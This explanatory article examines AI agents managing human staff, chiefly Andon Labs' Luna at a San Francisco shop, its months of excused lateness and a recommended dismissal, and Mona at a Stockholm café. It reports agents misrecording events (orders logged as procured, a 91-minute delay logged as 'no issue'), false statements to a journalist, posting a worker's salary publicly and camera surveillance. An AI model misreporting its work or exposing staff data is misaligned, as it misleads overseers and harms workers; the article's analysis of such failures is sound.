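# Delegating Personnel and Staffing Decisions to AI Agents: Memory, Monitoring and Human Oversight

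## AI agents as managers and the personnel decisions they take

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, payments and cameras, which takes a series of actions towards a goal that someone has set. Since 2026, a few agents have run small businesses with human staff, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Running these businesses involves personnel decisions, which are decisions about a particular worker, such as whether to hire them, which hours they get, whether they can have Friday off and what happens when they keep turning up late. Software was involved in such decisions long before 2026. Any use of software to direct, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers is usually called algorithmic management. Much of this software applies rules that people wrote beforehand. An agent interprets messages in ordinary language and writes back, which makes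 it more flexible but also harder to predict.

Lateness is a useful example for learning this subject. It is common, each instance is minor, and it usually becomes a problem only when repeated.

### One late arrival

Andon Labs put an AI agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. One morning in 2026, a worker messaged Luna to say they would arrive at 10:45. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, Luna replied, "Thanks for the heads-up - no problem at all", advised the worker not to speed, and added that the hour between ten and eleven was always quiet. The worker clocked in at 11:08, 23 minutes later than they had said.

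The reply is decent. Many human managers would have sent the same one, and it would probably have been right the first or second time someone was late. Whether it was right this time depends on what had happened on the earlier mornings, and therefore on what the model could take into account when it wrote the reply.

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next apart from its training. It works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. For a shop agent, that text would typically include the standing instructions, some recent conversation, any notes the surrounding software has loaded, and the new message. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) gives a short notation for how the agent then proceeds. In each step, the agent takes an action *a* on its current context *C* and produces an output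 *y*, so *y* = *a*(*C*). A separate operation updates the context with the result, and the loop repeats until a stop condition is met. The first context comes from the query that started the task and *R*, which stands for whatever the system has retained from earlier tasks and can be empty.

In that loop, the late worker's message is the query. The software adds whatever it loads by default, and the agent then chooses whether to think further, check its own earlier steps, or use a tool, such as one for looking at the rota, opening the camera feed, searching its files or sending a reply. If it replies straight away, the task ends. The loop has no built-in step for checking how often this has happened before.

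An agent can consider a worker's history only if the software loads it at the start or the agent searches for it in stored memory, the notes and files outside the context window. Otherwise, the model treats a worker's tenth late arrival much like the first.

If an agent doesn't leave a note at the end of a task, it can start the next one as if the first had never happened. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes how Luna noticed through a security camera that a worker was using a phone while the shop was quiet, and responded by tightening the phone rules in the staff handbook, which left a lasting note. But a note can be wrong if the model misunderstands what happened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes another Andon Labs agent that lost track of several orders under a flood of requests and recorded that it had procured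 items when it had not.

The clock-in at 11:08 is a separate event, and the agent may never see it. A new task begins if the time clock sends the agent a message, but if the clock only adds a row to a table, the agent won't see the row until something prompts it to open the table. Dividing the work among several agents adds another gap, because the model that answers a message may not be the one that holds the relevant record. Lichtenberg describes Andon Labs' businesses as divided in this way, with a lead agent above sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics.

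### Why an agent waits for a trigger

*ProEvent* (2026), a test in which agents must keep a person's timetable up to date from that person's chat messages, notes that most existing agents are reactive. They rely largely on explicit instructions and so risk missing time-sensitive information. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) defines the alternative, proactivity, as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a need, opportunity or problem without an explicit request. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a need may emerge gradually over many interactions, or call for action only after something later changes. Lateness fits that description fairly well, because no single message from a late worker shows the problem.

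The usual remedy is a heartbeat, the developers' term for a timer waking the agent at set intervals. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents remember to do things at the right moment. Some versions include a heartbeat every 30 or 60 virtual minutes, and its designers deliberately did not align the heartbeats with the times when something falls due.

A timer starts the agent but doesn't determine what it checks. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how developers set up AI companions, describes a recurring job in the agent framework OpenClaw that skips its turn when the checklist is empty. An agent designed this way could wake repeatedly all day without opening the attendance record if nobody had put attendance on the checklist. The study also found instructions that distinguish a remembered intention from a reminder that can wake the agent. A note reading "keep an eye on punctuality" would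 be an intention, while a job that starts a new task every Monday with the week's clock-ins attached would be a reminder.

*Target is starting to track employees’ unexcused lateness and absences* (Burleigh, 2026) describes a timekeeping program that the American retailer planned to start in September 2026 for its store and warehouse staff. Arriving more than eight minutes late adds a quarter of a point to a worker's record, missing a shift without the manager's approval adds one point, and missing it without telling the manager adds three. At three points the worker has a check-in with a supervisor, at five counselling becomes possible, and at twelve the worker loses the job. Points expire after 365 days, so a worker would have to be late 48 times within a year to be dismissed for lateness alone.

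The program adds every qualifying entry to the tally whether or not anyone asks. Like the early digital assistants described in *ProAgent* (2025), it acts automatically once preset conditions hold. It can't read a message about a cancelled train and judge whether the excuse is good, so somebody has to mark the lateness as excused. The agent can easily handle the message, but it keeps no count unless someone has built one or it creates one itself. A business can give an agent a counter as one of its tools, but someone still has to connect it.

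### Attendance, discipline and the formal employer

At its simplest, an attendance record lists a worker's scheduled and actual start times. Many employers, including Target, ignore the first few minutes of lateness. Beyond that, lateness is excused if the employer agreed to it beforehand or accepts the reason, and unexcused otherwise. Giving notice does not by itself excuse lateness. A worker who texts at 10:00 to say they will arrive at 10:45 has been considerate, but the policy and the manager determine whether the lateness counts against them.

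Luna had written an employee handbook for the shop. According to Mint, three unexcused late arrivals within a rolling 30-day period could bring a formal written warning under its attendance rule, and repeated lateness after a warning could bring reduced hours or dismissal. Because the period is rolling, each late arrival stops counting after 30 days. At Target, the same three late arrivals would add up to three quarters of a point and have no consequence.

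The handbook counts only unexcused late arrivals. If a friendly reply such as "no problem at all" amounts to an excuse, the count does not rise, and an agent that is pleasant every time will never reach its own threshold. A human manager can fall into the same habit, but one who has opened the shop late four times in a fortnight because of the same person tends to notice by the fourth.

Progressive discipline is a fixed sequence of steps, usually a verbal warning, then a written warning, then dismissal. The sequence gives the worker notice that the conduct is a problem and some time to change it, and it gives the employer a record of the warnings. Each step depends on the one before, so a written warning that refers to a conversation that never happened is weak, as is a dismissal with no warnings on file.

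The formal employer is the person or company that is party to the employment contract and is legally responsible for it. An AI agent is not a party to that contract. Andon Labs employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Lichtenberg quotes the company's assurance that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which it added "For now." Under the contract, Luna's decisions about workers are therefore Andon Labs' decisions, and the company has the legal duties that come with a dismissal.

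### Five degrees of delegation

"The AI manages the staff" can mean very different things, so it helps to distinguish five degrees of delegation by how far the agent goes before a person has to act.

| Degree | What the agent does | Staffing example | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Enters what happened | Logs an 11:08 clock-in against a 10:00 start | Notices, judges, acts |
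| Flagging | Draws a person's attention to a matter and proposes nothing | Tells the owner that a worker has three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days | Judges, acts |
| Recommending | Proposes a personnel decision, which has no effect until a person adopts it | Drafts a written warning and asks for approval | Approves, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Deciding | Settles the matter and leaves the execution to someone else | Refuses a leave request, which an office worker then enters in the payroll system | Executes |
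| Carrying out | Puts its own decision into effect | Publishes the rota, sends a job offer, cancels a worker's shifts | Nothing, unless someone steps in afterwards |

An agent that emails a dismissal letter after a person has made the decision is doing clerical work and doesn't belong in the last row.

The degree of delegation can vary across a single agent's tasks. Hiring at Andon Labs has reached the last degree. According to Lichtenberg, when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Rotas seem to be similar. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists staff schedules among dozens of daily decisions, most of them made without human input, and mentions a "Board" that Luna asks when it gets stuck. An agent's description of its own work deserves some caution, though, as PYMNTS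 reports that Luna wrongly told a journalist the shop sold tea.

Dismissal has been delegated to a lesser degree. Luna recommended parting ways with a worker, and staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). This is the third degree of delegation, with a human sign-off, which means a person must approve the decision before it takes effect. Much of the press still used the word "fired", as did Stan (2026) in the title *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

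The top rows of the table deserve more attention than they get, though people have reason to worry about the bottom rows. An agent writes its records in prose, so recording already involves judgement. In July 2026 a worker told Luna they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna logged this as "no issue", where a time clock would have logged 91 minutes. A person who signs off on recommendations can only approve or reject the ones that reach them, and a file full of "no issue" entries produces none.

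### Two kinds of error

An agent takes wrongful action when it issues a warning, cuts a worker's hours or recommends a dismissal without support from the facts or the rules. For example, it might count a late arrival that the manager had excused, or skip a step of the disciplinary sequence. Missed action is a failure to act when action is due, such as not issuing a warning after a worker's third unexcused late arrival.

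Whether action was "due" can be unclear. Mint's version of Luna's handbook says three unexcused late arrivals "could" lead to a written warning, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) says they "would" trigger one. If the rule says "would", letting the third late arrival pass breaks it. If it says "could", letting it pass may be discretion, at least for a while, and the error is never having considered whether to give a warning.

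An undeserved warning is easier to discover than a missed one, because the worker who receives it knows about it and has every reason to object. When the agent fails to send a warning, colleagues may complain and customers may find the door locked, but the first sign often comes when someone checks the record and finds weeks of violations. The detection delay is the time between a rule being broken and someone acting on it. A missed action involves such a delay even if someone eventually corrects it.

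When an agent applies a simple threshold, making it stricter means that it misses fewer problems but wrongs more people. Under progressive discipline, however, the first error can cause the second. If the agent fails to give a warning that was due in April, a dismissal in July can become wrongful because the worker never had the notice that the earlier step was meant to provide. Some improvements, above all an accurate attendance record, should reduce both errors.

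### What evidence there is

Very little of the evidence on these questions concerns language-model agents that manage real staff. The central case is the dismissal at Andon Market, a shop that began with two full-time workers. Andon Labs, which runs the shop, is quoted in The Star calling the dismissal "a single event" and saying it had to remind the agent to act. The company also runs the café, and most of what is known about either business comes from its own posts and interviews, which newspapers then retell. According to News Anyway, the company's stated aim is to demonstrate that AI can hire and manage people, so its reports of success need more support than its reports of failure, which run against its interest.

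The other evidence is indirect. Records and surveys of older workplace software cover far more workers, but most of that software can't read a text message. Some tests give models written staffing situations, including Andon Labs' replay of the dismissal on seven models, and others test memory, such as *PM-Bench*, where the days are virtual. Psychologists have run experiments on people who review a machine's recommendation, usually about something other than staff. Legislation and court rulings set out an employer's duties to workers, whatever tool the employer used. Human managers also consult chatbots about their staff. Gilman (2025), in *Your manager might be asking AI*, reported that bosses were turning to AI for major personnel decisions. In such cases the manager has already noticed the problem and typed it in, so these cases provide little evidence about an agent that has to notice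 problems itself.

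## The dismissal at Andon Market in 2026

Andon Labs announced the dismissal in a blog post on 14 August 2026. Time reported it the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), citing the shop's management logs and an interview with Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson. Business Insider also interviewed the company. Newspapers in several countries then retold these accounts, but their versions differ on important points, such as whether Luna had ever warned the worker.

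Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian retelling of the Time article, notes that automated systems had dismissed people before, especially temporary workers under algorithmic management. Andon Labs says only that it knows of no earlier case in which a language model, acting as the manager, decided to dismiss someone.

### The shop and its manager

The shop is at 2102 Union Street in Cow Hollow, San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Andon Labs took the premises on a three-year lease and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop there and run it at a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock (books, candles, prints, games), set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff, some of them after a single phone call of five to 15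 minutes.

Luna runs the shop through email, a phone line, the card and security cameras. According to Claw Times, it sees only still images from the cameras, so it has less information than a person in the shop would. The day after the opening, Luna lost the rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

The shop opened on 1 April 2026, according to Pirate Wires (2026), and Luna had hired three people by the time of the dismissal. Andon Labs is their formal employer. The shop has lost money. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. Petersson told Time that Luna's approach to management had contributed to the losses. But according to AI Directory, Andon Labs calls the shop a controlled experiment and doesn't expect it to make money. An ordinary shop owner losing money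 at that rate would have a strong reason to deal with a worker who opens late. Andon Labs also had a reason to wait and see what Luna would do.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote the handbook because Andon Labs asked it whether the store had basic employer rules, according to company posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US*. The store had none, and Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder, dates the handbook to six days before the hiring. Under the handbook's attendance rule, the third unexcused late arrival within 30 days could bring a written warning.

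Luna could still find the handbook at some point after the first staff had started work, when Luna saw a worker on their phone and edited it to tighten the phone rules. Andon Labs said the handbook later "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and on one Sunday, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna's own rule allowed a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. Because the worker was on time for only six shifts, the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the first three late arrivals met the rule's conditions, Luna should have acted around then, when the worker still had at least 14 shifts to go.

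Luna forgave the lateness, usually in a friendly tone. The reply to the worker who promised to arrive at 10:45 and clocked in at 11:08 comes from this case. That morning is hard to classify because Luna had accepted the 10:45 arrival in advance, and arguably excused it, but had not accepted the further 23 minutes.

According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other eleven pass without comment. These figures may be unreliable, because TechFeed is retelling another outlet's article and misdates the shop's opening to 2025. If they are right, Luna's incomplete record still had twice as many entries as the rule required, so a manager with only those notes and the handbook would have had grounds to consider a warning.

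According to TechFeed, the worker also bought snacks for private use on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Luna's notes raise the accuracy of the worker's time records, with a reminder to work only authorised hours and to clock out at closing time.

### From a verbal warning to a dismissal

An Andon Labs staff member eventually stepped in and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the handbook, as quoted in The Star. Luna found it and looked at the worker's lateness again.

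Luna first proposed a documented verbal warning about punctuality and clocking, according to the log entry printed in Mint, with a note that further trouble would lead to a written warning and then to dismissal. It described dismissal as premature because there was "no prior formal step on file", but added that it was ready to go further if the staff saw a reason that it was "underweighting". Luna proposed the verbal warning after 17 late arrivals, although its own rule provided for a written warning after three.

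The staff member then told Luna that several formal conversations with the worker had already taken place offline. In the same exchange, according to The Indian Express, the staff member mentioned the worker's continuous lateness and an impression that something went wrong on every shift, and wrote: "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit."

Luna reviewed the worker's history and recommended dismissal. According to TechFeed, its reasons were the lateness, breaches of the rules on money, ignored instructions and general unreliability. Luna also offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative, but the people who reviewed the recommendation chose dismissal. Luna advised doing it in a conversation, which a human had to hold. Staff at Andon Labs carried out the dismissal in July.

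The worker kept working between the approval and the departure, at least once alone. During that shift they messaged Luna that they were heading out to a store and would be back soon. In a reply printed by Mint, Luna began "STOP, please do not leave" and told the worker to turn round if they had already gone. At 16:10 the front-door camera showed an empty shop with the door open. Luna reported this to its Board at Andon Labs as a significant performance issue that "reinforces the separation already greenlit".

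That last phrase shows that the approval came before the walk-out. The walk-out therefore can't have been one of the grounds for the recommendation, although a reader who sees it on a list of the worker's misconduct could easily assume it was. The episode also shows that Luna could be strict. It had let a shop stay shut for 68 minutes on a Sunday without issuing a warning, but when a worker left the open shop unattended, it objected at once and wrote up the incident.

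### What changed Luna's answer

Luna moved from no action to a verbal warning and then to dismissal. Along the way, Andon Labs gave it three inputs, each of which mixed information with some pressure.

| Input from Andon Labs | New information | Pressure | Luna's next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search your memory for the handbook | The attendance rule, which Luna had written but no longer had in its context window | Some, since the request implies that the rule matters now | A documented verbal warning |
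| Formal conversations have already taken place | Earlier steps had failed to stop the lateness | Little in the statement itself | None reported before the next input |
| Think about whether this is "the right fit" | Almost none, apart from a vague remark about every shift | Strong | Dismissal, with a final written warning as the alternative |

Even the first input may have put more pressure on Luna than most accounts suggest. TechFeed reports that Andon Labs asked Luna to look for the handbook and for grounds for dismissal, while Mint mentions only the handbook. If TechFeed is right, its staff had mentioned dismissal before Luna proposed anything, which would explain why the first log entry includes a statement that the case had not reached that point.

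Luna had held back from dismissal because it found no earlier formal step, so it had good reason to change its answer when the staff member told it that there had been several formal conversations. Under the handbook, repeated lateness after a warning could lead to dismissal, and a careful human adviser who learned the same thing would probably have become more severe too. However, the same rule also allowed the manager to cut the worker's hours, and the news did not rule out the final warning that Luna itself put forward.

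The handbook requires a manager to count late arrivals and check which warnings the worker has had. Asking about "the right fit" replaces those checks with a standard that has no threshold, so a worker can hardly show that they meet it. Petersson conceded to Time that this was "a leading question" which signalled the answer he wanted. The question came from the organisation that controls Luna's money, tools and instructions.

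Press accounts differ on which of the two inputs led Luna to recommend dismissal. Mint describes the situation as changing when Luna was told about the conversations. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* doesn't mention the conversations, and reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after staff asked it to think harder about the worker's suitability. Neither account can settle the matter, because Luna made no reported proposal between the two inputs. Separating their effects would require rerunning the exchange once with only the news of the conversations and once with only the leading prompt. Andon Labs replayed the case on seven models, but according to TechFeed it used the same scenario each time, which tests the two inputs only in combination.

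The formal conversations are also hard to treat as fact because Luna had only a staff member's word for them. Its own search had found no formal step, and it had no obvious way to check what had been said to the worker offline. Published versions of the staff member's statement also vary in strength. Mint reports formal conversations, The Indian Express describes several offline conversations about the lateness, and TechFeed includes a written warning. In Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, the staff member tells the model that somebody had issued previous warnings. Under progressive discipline, a written warning is a full step beyond a talk, and the case for dismissal is much weaker if there was only a talk.

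The review that followed could do little to correct these problems, because Andon Labs had supplied the decisive information and hinted at the answer it then approved. A reviewer from the same company might have caught an invented rule or a miscounted shift, but an overstated account of the earlier conversations would have been much harder to catch because it came from the company's own staff.

### Would a human have acted sooner?

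Petersson defended the dismissal by saying that a human "would have fired this person much earlier, so we didn't think this was unethical", according to NDTV, which quotes Time. He made a similar point to Business Insider, rejecting the idea that the experiment showed an AI manager to be more ruthless or worse for the employee. The Next Web adds that the company would have stepped in over an illegal or unethical decision, and that the attendance policy had been clear.

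The first half of the defence is plausible. A worker who is late for three quarters of their shifts, in a shop that can't open without them, would test most managers' patience, and one of the worker's colleagues told Time that he agreed. But the humans involved in this case didn't dismiss the worker much earlier. If Andon Labs staff held those formal conversations, they knew about the lateness, took it seriously enough to raise it several times and had full authority to end the contract. They may have held back to see what Luna would do, which would be reasonable in an experiment. That would also make the company partly responsible for the delay, so the case doesn't reliably show how quickly a human manager would have acted.

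What the human would have done sooner also matters, because the handbook called for a warning first. A warning after the third late arrival might have led to dismissal by the twelfth, or the worker might have become punctual by the fifth. Comparing the two dismissal dates leaves out the second possibility. The offline conversations may have given the worker a chance to improve, but no account records when they took place or how many of the 17 late arrivals came after them.

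The argument goes from "a human would have done it earlier" to "it wasn't unethical". This is a fairly good answer to the fear that an AI manager is harsher than a person, since Luna's mistakes mostly went in the worker's favour and its first proposal was more lenient than the rule. It doesn't answer complaints about the procedure, because a bad process can still produce a fair outcome. A worker whose manager keeps telling them that lateness is no problem has some reason to believe it. If other people at the company were telling them the opposite, the worker had two managers with different standards, and only one of them had the company's record of discipline.

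Petersson is less relaxed about the future. He told Time that developers are training models to be "more ruthless" and to follow goals, and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them. The dismissal at Andon Market is weak evidence for or against that worry. Luna was lenient while its attendance rule was missing from its context, and the same model might have been considerably stricter if it had had the handbook in context on every shift. Tests are needed to measure how strict models are when they have both the rule and the record, and the shop ran no such comparison.

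### What the employees said

Felix Carson, who works at the shop, told Time that a human manager would probably have let the worker go sooner, but he still disliked working under an AI manager. Asked whether AI managers would become common, he answered, "I would at least hope not." In Profile's retelling, he called working under one disgusting and said he was there because he needed a job. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* attributes similar words to "other workers", which probably makes one man's opinion look widely shared.

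Pirate Wires visited the shop and found an employee who was much more at ease. He had worked there part-time from the start, and called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him. He told the reporter that his former colleague had been unreliable and really strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna couldn't run the shop at a profit.

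The two interviews sound opposed, but both describe Luna as putting very little pressure on its staff, which is the most important point here. A person can find such a manager both easy to work for and repellent. Both interviews may even be with the same person, since Pirate Wires doesn't name the man it spoke to and only two of the three people Luna had hired were left. In each interview, the speaker was still employed by Andon Labs and had worked alongside someone whose lateness may have made the speaker's own days harder.

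The dismissed worker has given no public account and did not answer Time's request for comment. The public record therefore doesn't include why the worker was late, which could range from indifference to illness or a second job, what they thought of Luna's replies, or whether they would consider the offline conversations formal warnings. Time withheld the worker's identity under an agreement with Andon Labs. Anthropic, which makes the model, had not replied to Time when the article appeared.

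### Where the accounts disagree

Andon Labs stated in its post of 14 August that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 "at the time", while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each is probably correct for a different period. AI Directory names Sonnet 4.6 in its description of the April opening, and Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) dates from 28 May, so the company seems to have changed the model after the shop opened. The company's statement is the better source for which model Luna was running at the time of the dismissal.

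If the model changed, Sonnet 4.6 probably wrote the handbook, since Luna wrote it before the first staff arrived, and Opus 4.8 later proposed a verbal warning under it. The model that needed reminding of the rules would then not have written them, although many headlines described an AI forgetting its own rules. It would have known of them only if the software or a search had supplied the handbook. The earlier model may also have written some of the friendly replies, depending on when the 23 shifts began.

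The accounts contradict each other on whether Luna had warned the worker. According to The Next Web, Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months before the dismissal. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) also cites Andon Labs as saying that Luna issued repeated warnings. Mint reports that Luna excused each late arrival and issued no warning. The first two accounts may not be independent, since both appear to rely on the same interview with Business Insider. Mint has better evidence because it prints Luna's own log entry about the absence of any formal step, written before anyone had a reason to alter the story. Luna may have sent informal reminders that an interviewer could fairly describe as warnings, or someone retelling the case may have credited Luna with warnings that humans had given.

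None of the accounts names who held the formal conversations, but the evidence points to staff at Andon Labs. The conversations took place offline, Luna's only presence in the shop is a phone and some cameras, and Luna found no record of the conversations in its files. If staff did hold them, people had taken over the discipline of a worker whom Luna was supposed to manage, without telling Luna. That is hard to reconcile with the company's position, as Ynetnews reports it from Time, that humans step in only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. It also affects how to judge the first proposal. Luna was right that its file recorded no formal steps, but the file was incomplete because the people who had taken those steps had left them out.

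The Star reports that Luna took weeks to act, while The Indian Express and NDTV report months. A warning was due by the ninth shift at the latest, and the worker had 14 shifts left after that. Those would take just under three weeks at five shifts a week, or seven weeks at two. Pirate Wires found at least one part-time employee in the shop, so both rates are possible. "Months" fits only if the worker had few shifts each week, if the 23 shifts are part of a longer record, or if the writers counted from the day Luna wrote the handbook.

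### How far one case goes

Andon Labs had much to gain from this story. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup behind it, and admits that his own article helps. The company also published the embarrassing parts (the lost handbook, the nudge and the leading question), which makes its account somewhat more credible. But this counts for less than it would for an ordinary retailer because, as The Next Web observes, Andon Labs exists to find the ways in which agents fail, so a failing agent is also good publicity for it. The quoted log entries are more useful evidence than the company's motives or openness because they show what Luna proposed and why, even if the company chose which entries to release.

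The company was surprised that the model went through with it, writing in its post, "We weren't sure that current AI models would make this decision". The case shows that a language model with a worker's record, a rule that permits dismissal and a hint from above will recommend dismissal, at least once. It can't show how often a model would do so without the hint, or what it would recommend for a worker whose record is less one-sided than 17 late arrivals out of 23.

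The case is better evidence of what an agent can miss. No control group is needed to establish that Luna, the shop's manager, let a worker pass the threshold for a warning and then let at least 14 more shifts go by without acting on it. How general the problem is remains open. The Next Web claims that every decision of consequence has followed a human prompt, which is too strong. Andon Market lists orders and changes to staff schedules that no human approved first, and Luna rewrote the phone rules without being asked after seeing a phone in a single camera image, though it did nothing about a pattern spread over 23 shifts.

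## What records and surveys show about software that manages staff

Luna recommended dismissing a worker after months of routine staffing work, and those months are a better guide to how an AI agent manages people than the one decision that made the news. Andon Labs has also put a second agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Both agents let a great deal pass. The software that warehouses and delivery platforms have used for years tends instead to be too strict. It counts every minute, and people can lose their jobs over a number that has an innocent explanation.

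### Mona and the café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026, about two weeks after the shop in San Francisco. *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026) describes how the café's AI manager, Mona, handles everything from hiring to ordering supplies, while human baristas make and serve the coffee. Like Luna, Mona gives instructions through the workplace messaging service Slack.

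The two agents have run on different companies' models. Luna has used versions of Anthropic's Claude. Mona started on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and later moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Ynet's Hebrew edition. A quirk of one model is therefore unlikely to explain a mistake that both agents make. The surrounding software could still be at fault, because Andon Labs set up both businesses.

Mona is best known for its odd purchases. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on orders of 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, which means that they were checking their manager's work. One of them told the Swedish press that every delivery worried him because he never knew what Mona had ordered. Kaia Rivera, who opens the San Francisco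 shop in the mornings, made a similar complaint about Luna in a New York Times report: "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* summarises that report.

### Every request approved

Luna and Mona together approved all 26 leave requests they received and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to Andon Labs figures reported by TechFeed. Entrepreneur attributes all 27 late arrivals to Luna's staff and reports that Luna answered each with some version of "no worries" or "no stress".

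A run of 26 approvals is weaker evidence than it sounds. A manager who refused one request in ten at random would still approve 26 in a row about 6% of the time (0.9^26), and if most requests were easy to grant, the run would hardly be surprising. The consequences are stronger evidence. According to Entrepreneur, some requests came at the last minute and left the shop with no staff, so it had to close. A manager weighing requests against the rota would at least have asked a colleague to swap. Some of these workers may have been ill, in which case the approval was right and the failure was not finding cover.

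The 27 late arrivals don't represent 27 missed warnings. If the total includes the dismissed worker's 17, only ten remain for everyone else, and nobody else may have reached the handbook's threshold of three in 30 days. Luna wrote that handbook for the shop, and it's unclear whether the café had an equivalent rule. The total therefore shows how the agents replied to lateness, but most of the harm may have come from one person's case.

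Luna logged the 91-minute delay as "no issue" despite the recent dismissal for lateness. News Anyway reports that Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and was by then running on Claude Fable 5, a newer model than the one that had recommended the dismissal. One morning is too little evidence to tell whether newer models are more or less lenient.

Approving everything isn't always in the worker's interest. TechFeed reports that Luna approved a seven-day working week, for which California law can require extra pay. The worker loses a day of rest, and Andon Labs, as the formal employer, may owe money that Luna didn't take into account. A worker who had forgotten her credit card once asked for a small advance on her wages. According to Entrepreneur, Luna immediately offered to send the money through the payment app Venmo, although it had no account there.

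Petersson told the Times that it was promising to see AI prioritise employees' wellbeing, but he also took the experiment as proof that businesses shouldn't give AI full control. The second conclusion has better support. Luna and Mona were accommodating when a worker asked for something but much less considerate when nobody had asked.

### Night messages, lost rotas and other people's money

The AI chatbot Mona messages a barista at all hours of the night, doesn't remember his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases himself, according to an AFP report published by Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations* names the barista as Grzelczak and describes the pay as competitive. Luna also tended to contact people late at night and at weekends.

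An agent sends messages whenever something triggers it, so workers may get them at 3 a.m. unless the software holds them until morning. A human manager who sends a message at that hour usually knows that this is unusual. The employee has to guess whether the boss expects an answer. This looks easy to fix, since Andon Labs could restrict the hours in which its agents can message staff.

An agent can approve every holiday request and still forget the dates later, so the forgotten holidays are compatible with the perfect approval record. After the agent agrees to a request, somebody or something has to store the dates, and the agent has to leave them free when it draws up the rota. A count of approvals covers only the agent's reply, so it would miss cases where the dates were lost afterwards and the worker was given a shift on an approved day off. Andon Labs would learn more by counting how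 often people got the days off that its agents had approved. The barista's complaint dates from the café's first weeks, so Mona may have improved since.

Mona asks for money at least partly because it can't shop in person. Ynet reports that it missed the bakery's ordering deadline several times and that staff had to buy pastries elsewhere. A worker who covers such a purchase is lending money to his employer because his manager made a mistake, and he may find it awkward to refuse. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), the café had less than $5,000 of its original budget left by May, which might worry anyone waiting for repayment.

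Luna's worst scheduling failure was the lost rota on the day after the opening, though accounts differ. Moneywise says Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the second day, while Success places the missing shift on opening day. These are probably versions of the same event, and the second day is better supported. The Ukrainian site BZH Life, citing a Bloomberg article, reports that Luna also planned too few staff for the weekend peak and changed the plan after talking to the team. Moneywise adds that Luna arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs employee to be at the shop early one Sunday, when the employee wasn't due to work.

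When nobody covers an opening shift, people notice within minutes because the door is locked. This error is therefore much less dangerous than a missed warning, even if it's more embarrassing on the day.

Privacy problems are harder to notice from outside. Entrepreneur reports that Luna posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel. According to PYMNTS, Luna also tightened the phone rules because of a camera image, which Petersson himself called "dystopian". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists both businesses in its database of AI incidents. Its entry on Luna, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), includes surveillance among the harms.

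The database is a poor source for judging how serious these events were. A language model writes the entries, and the entry on the café, OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), contradicts itself. According to its summary, "no direct harm has yet occurred", but according to its explanation of the classification, Mona has directly led to violations of labour rights and harmed an employee's wellbeing. Both passages rely on the same press reports about the barista, so treating the entry as separate evidence would count his case twice.

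### Pay, and an offer below the minimum wage

Pay seems to be one of the better parts of the record. Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical team, told AFP that Mona had chosen a good salary, and added, "If she hadn't, we would have stepped in." The staff would have been paid decently whatever Mona chose, so the result is hard to interpret. An article in Success magazine claims that Luna paid women two dollars an hour less than a man it had hired. This would be serious if true, but the article is the only source, and with so few employees a difference in experience or hours could explain the gap.

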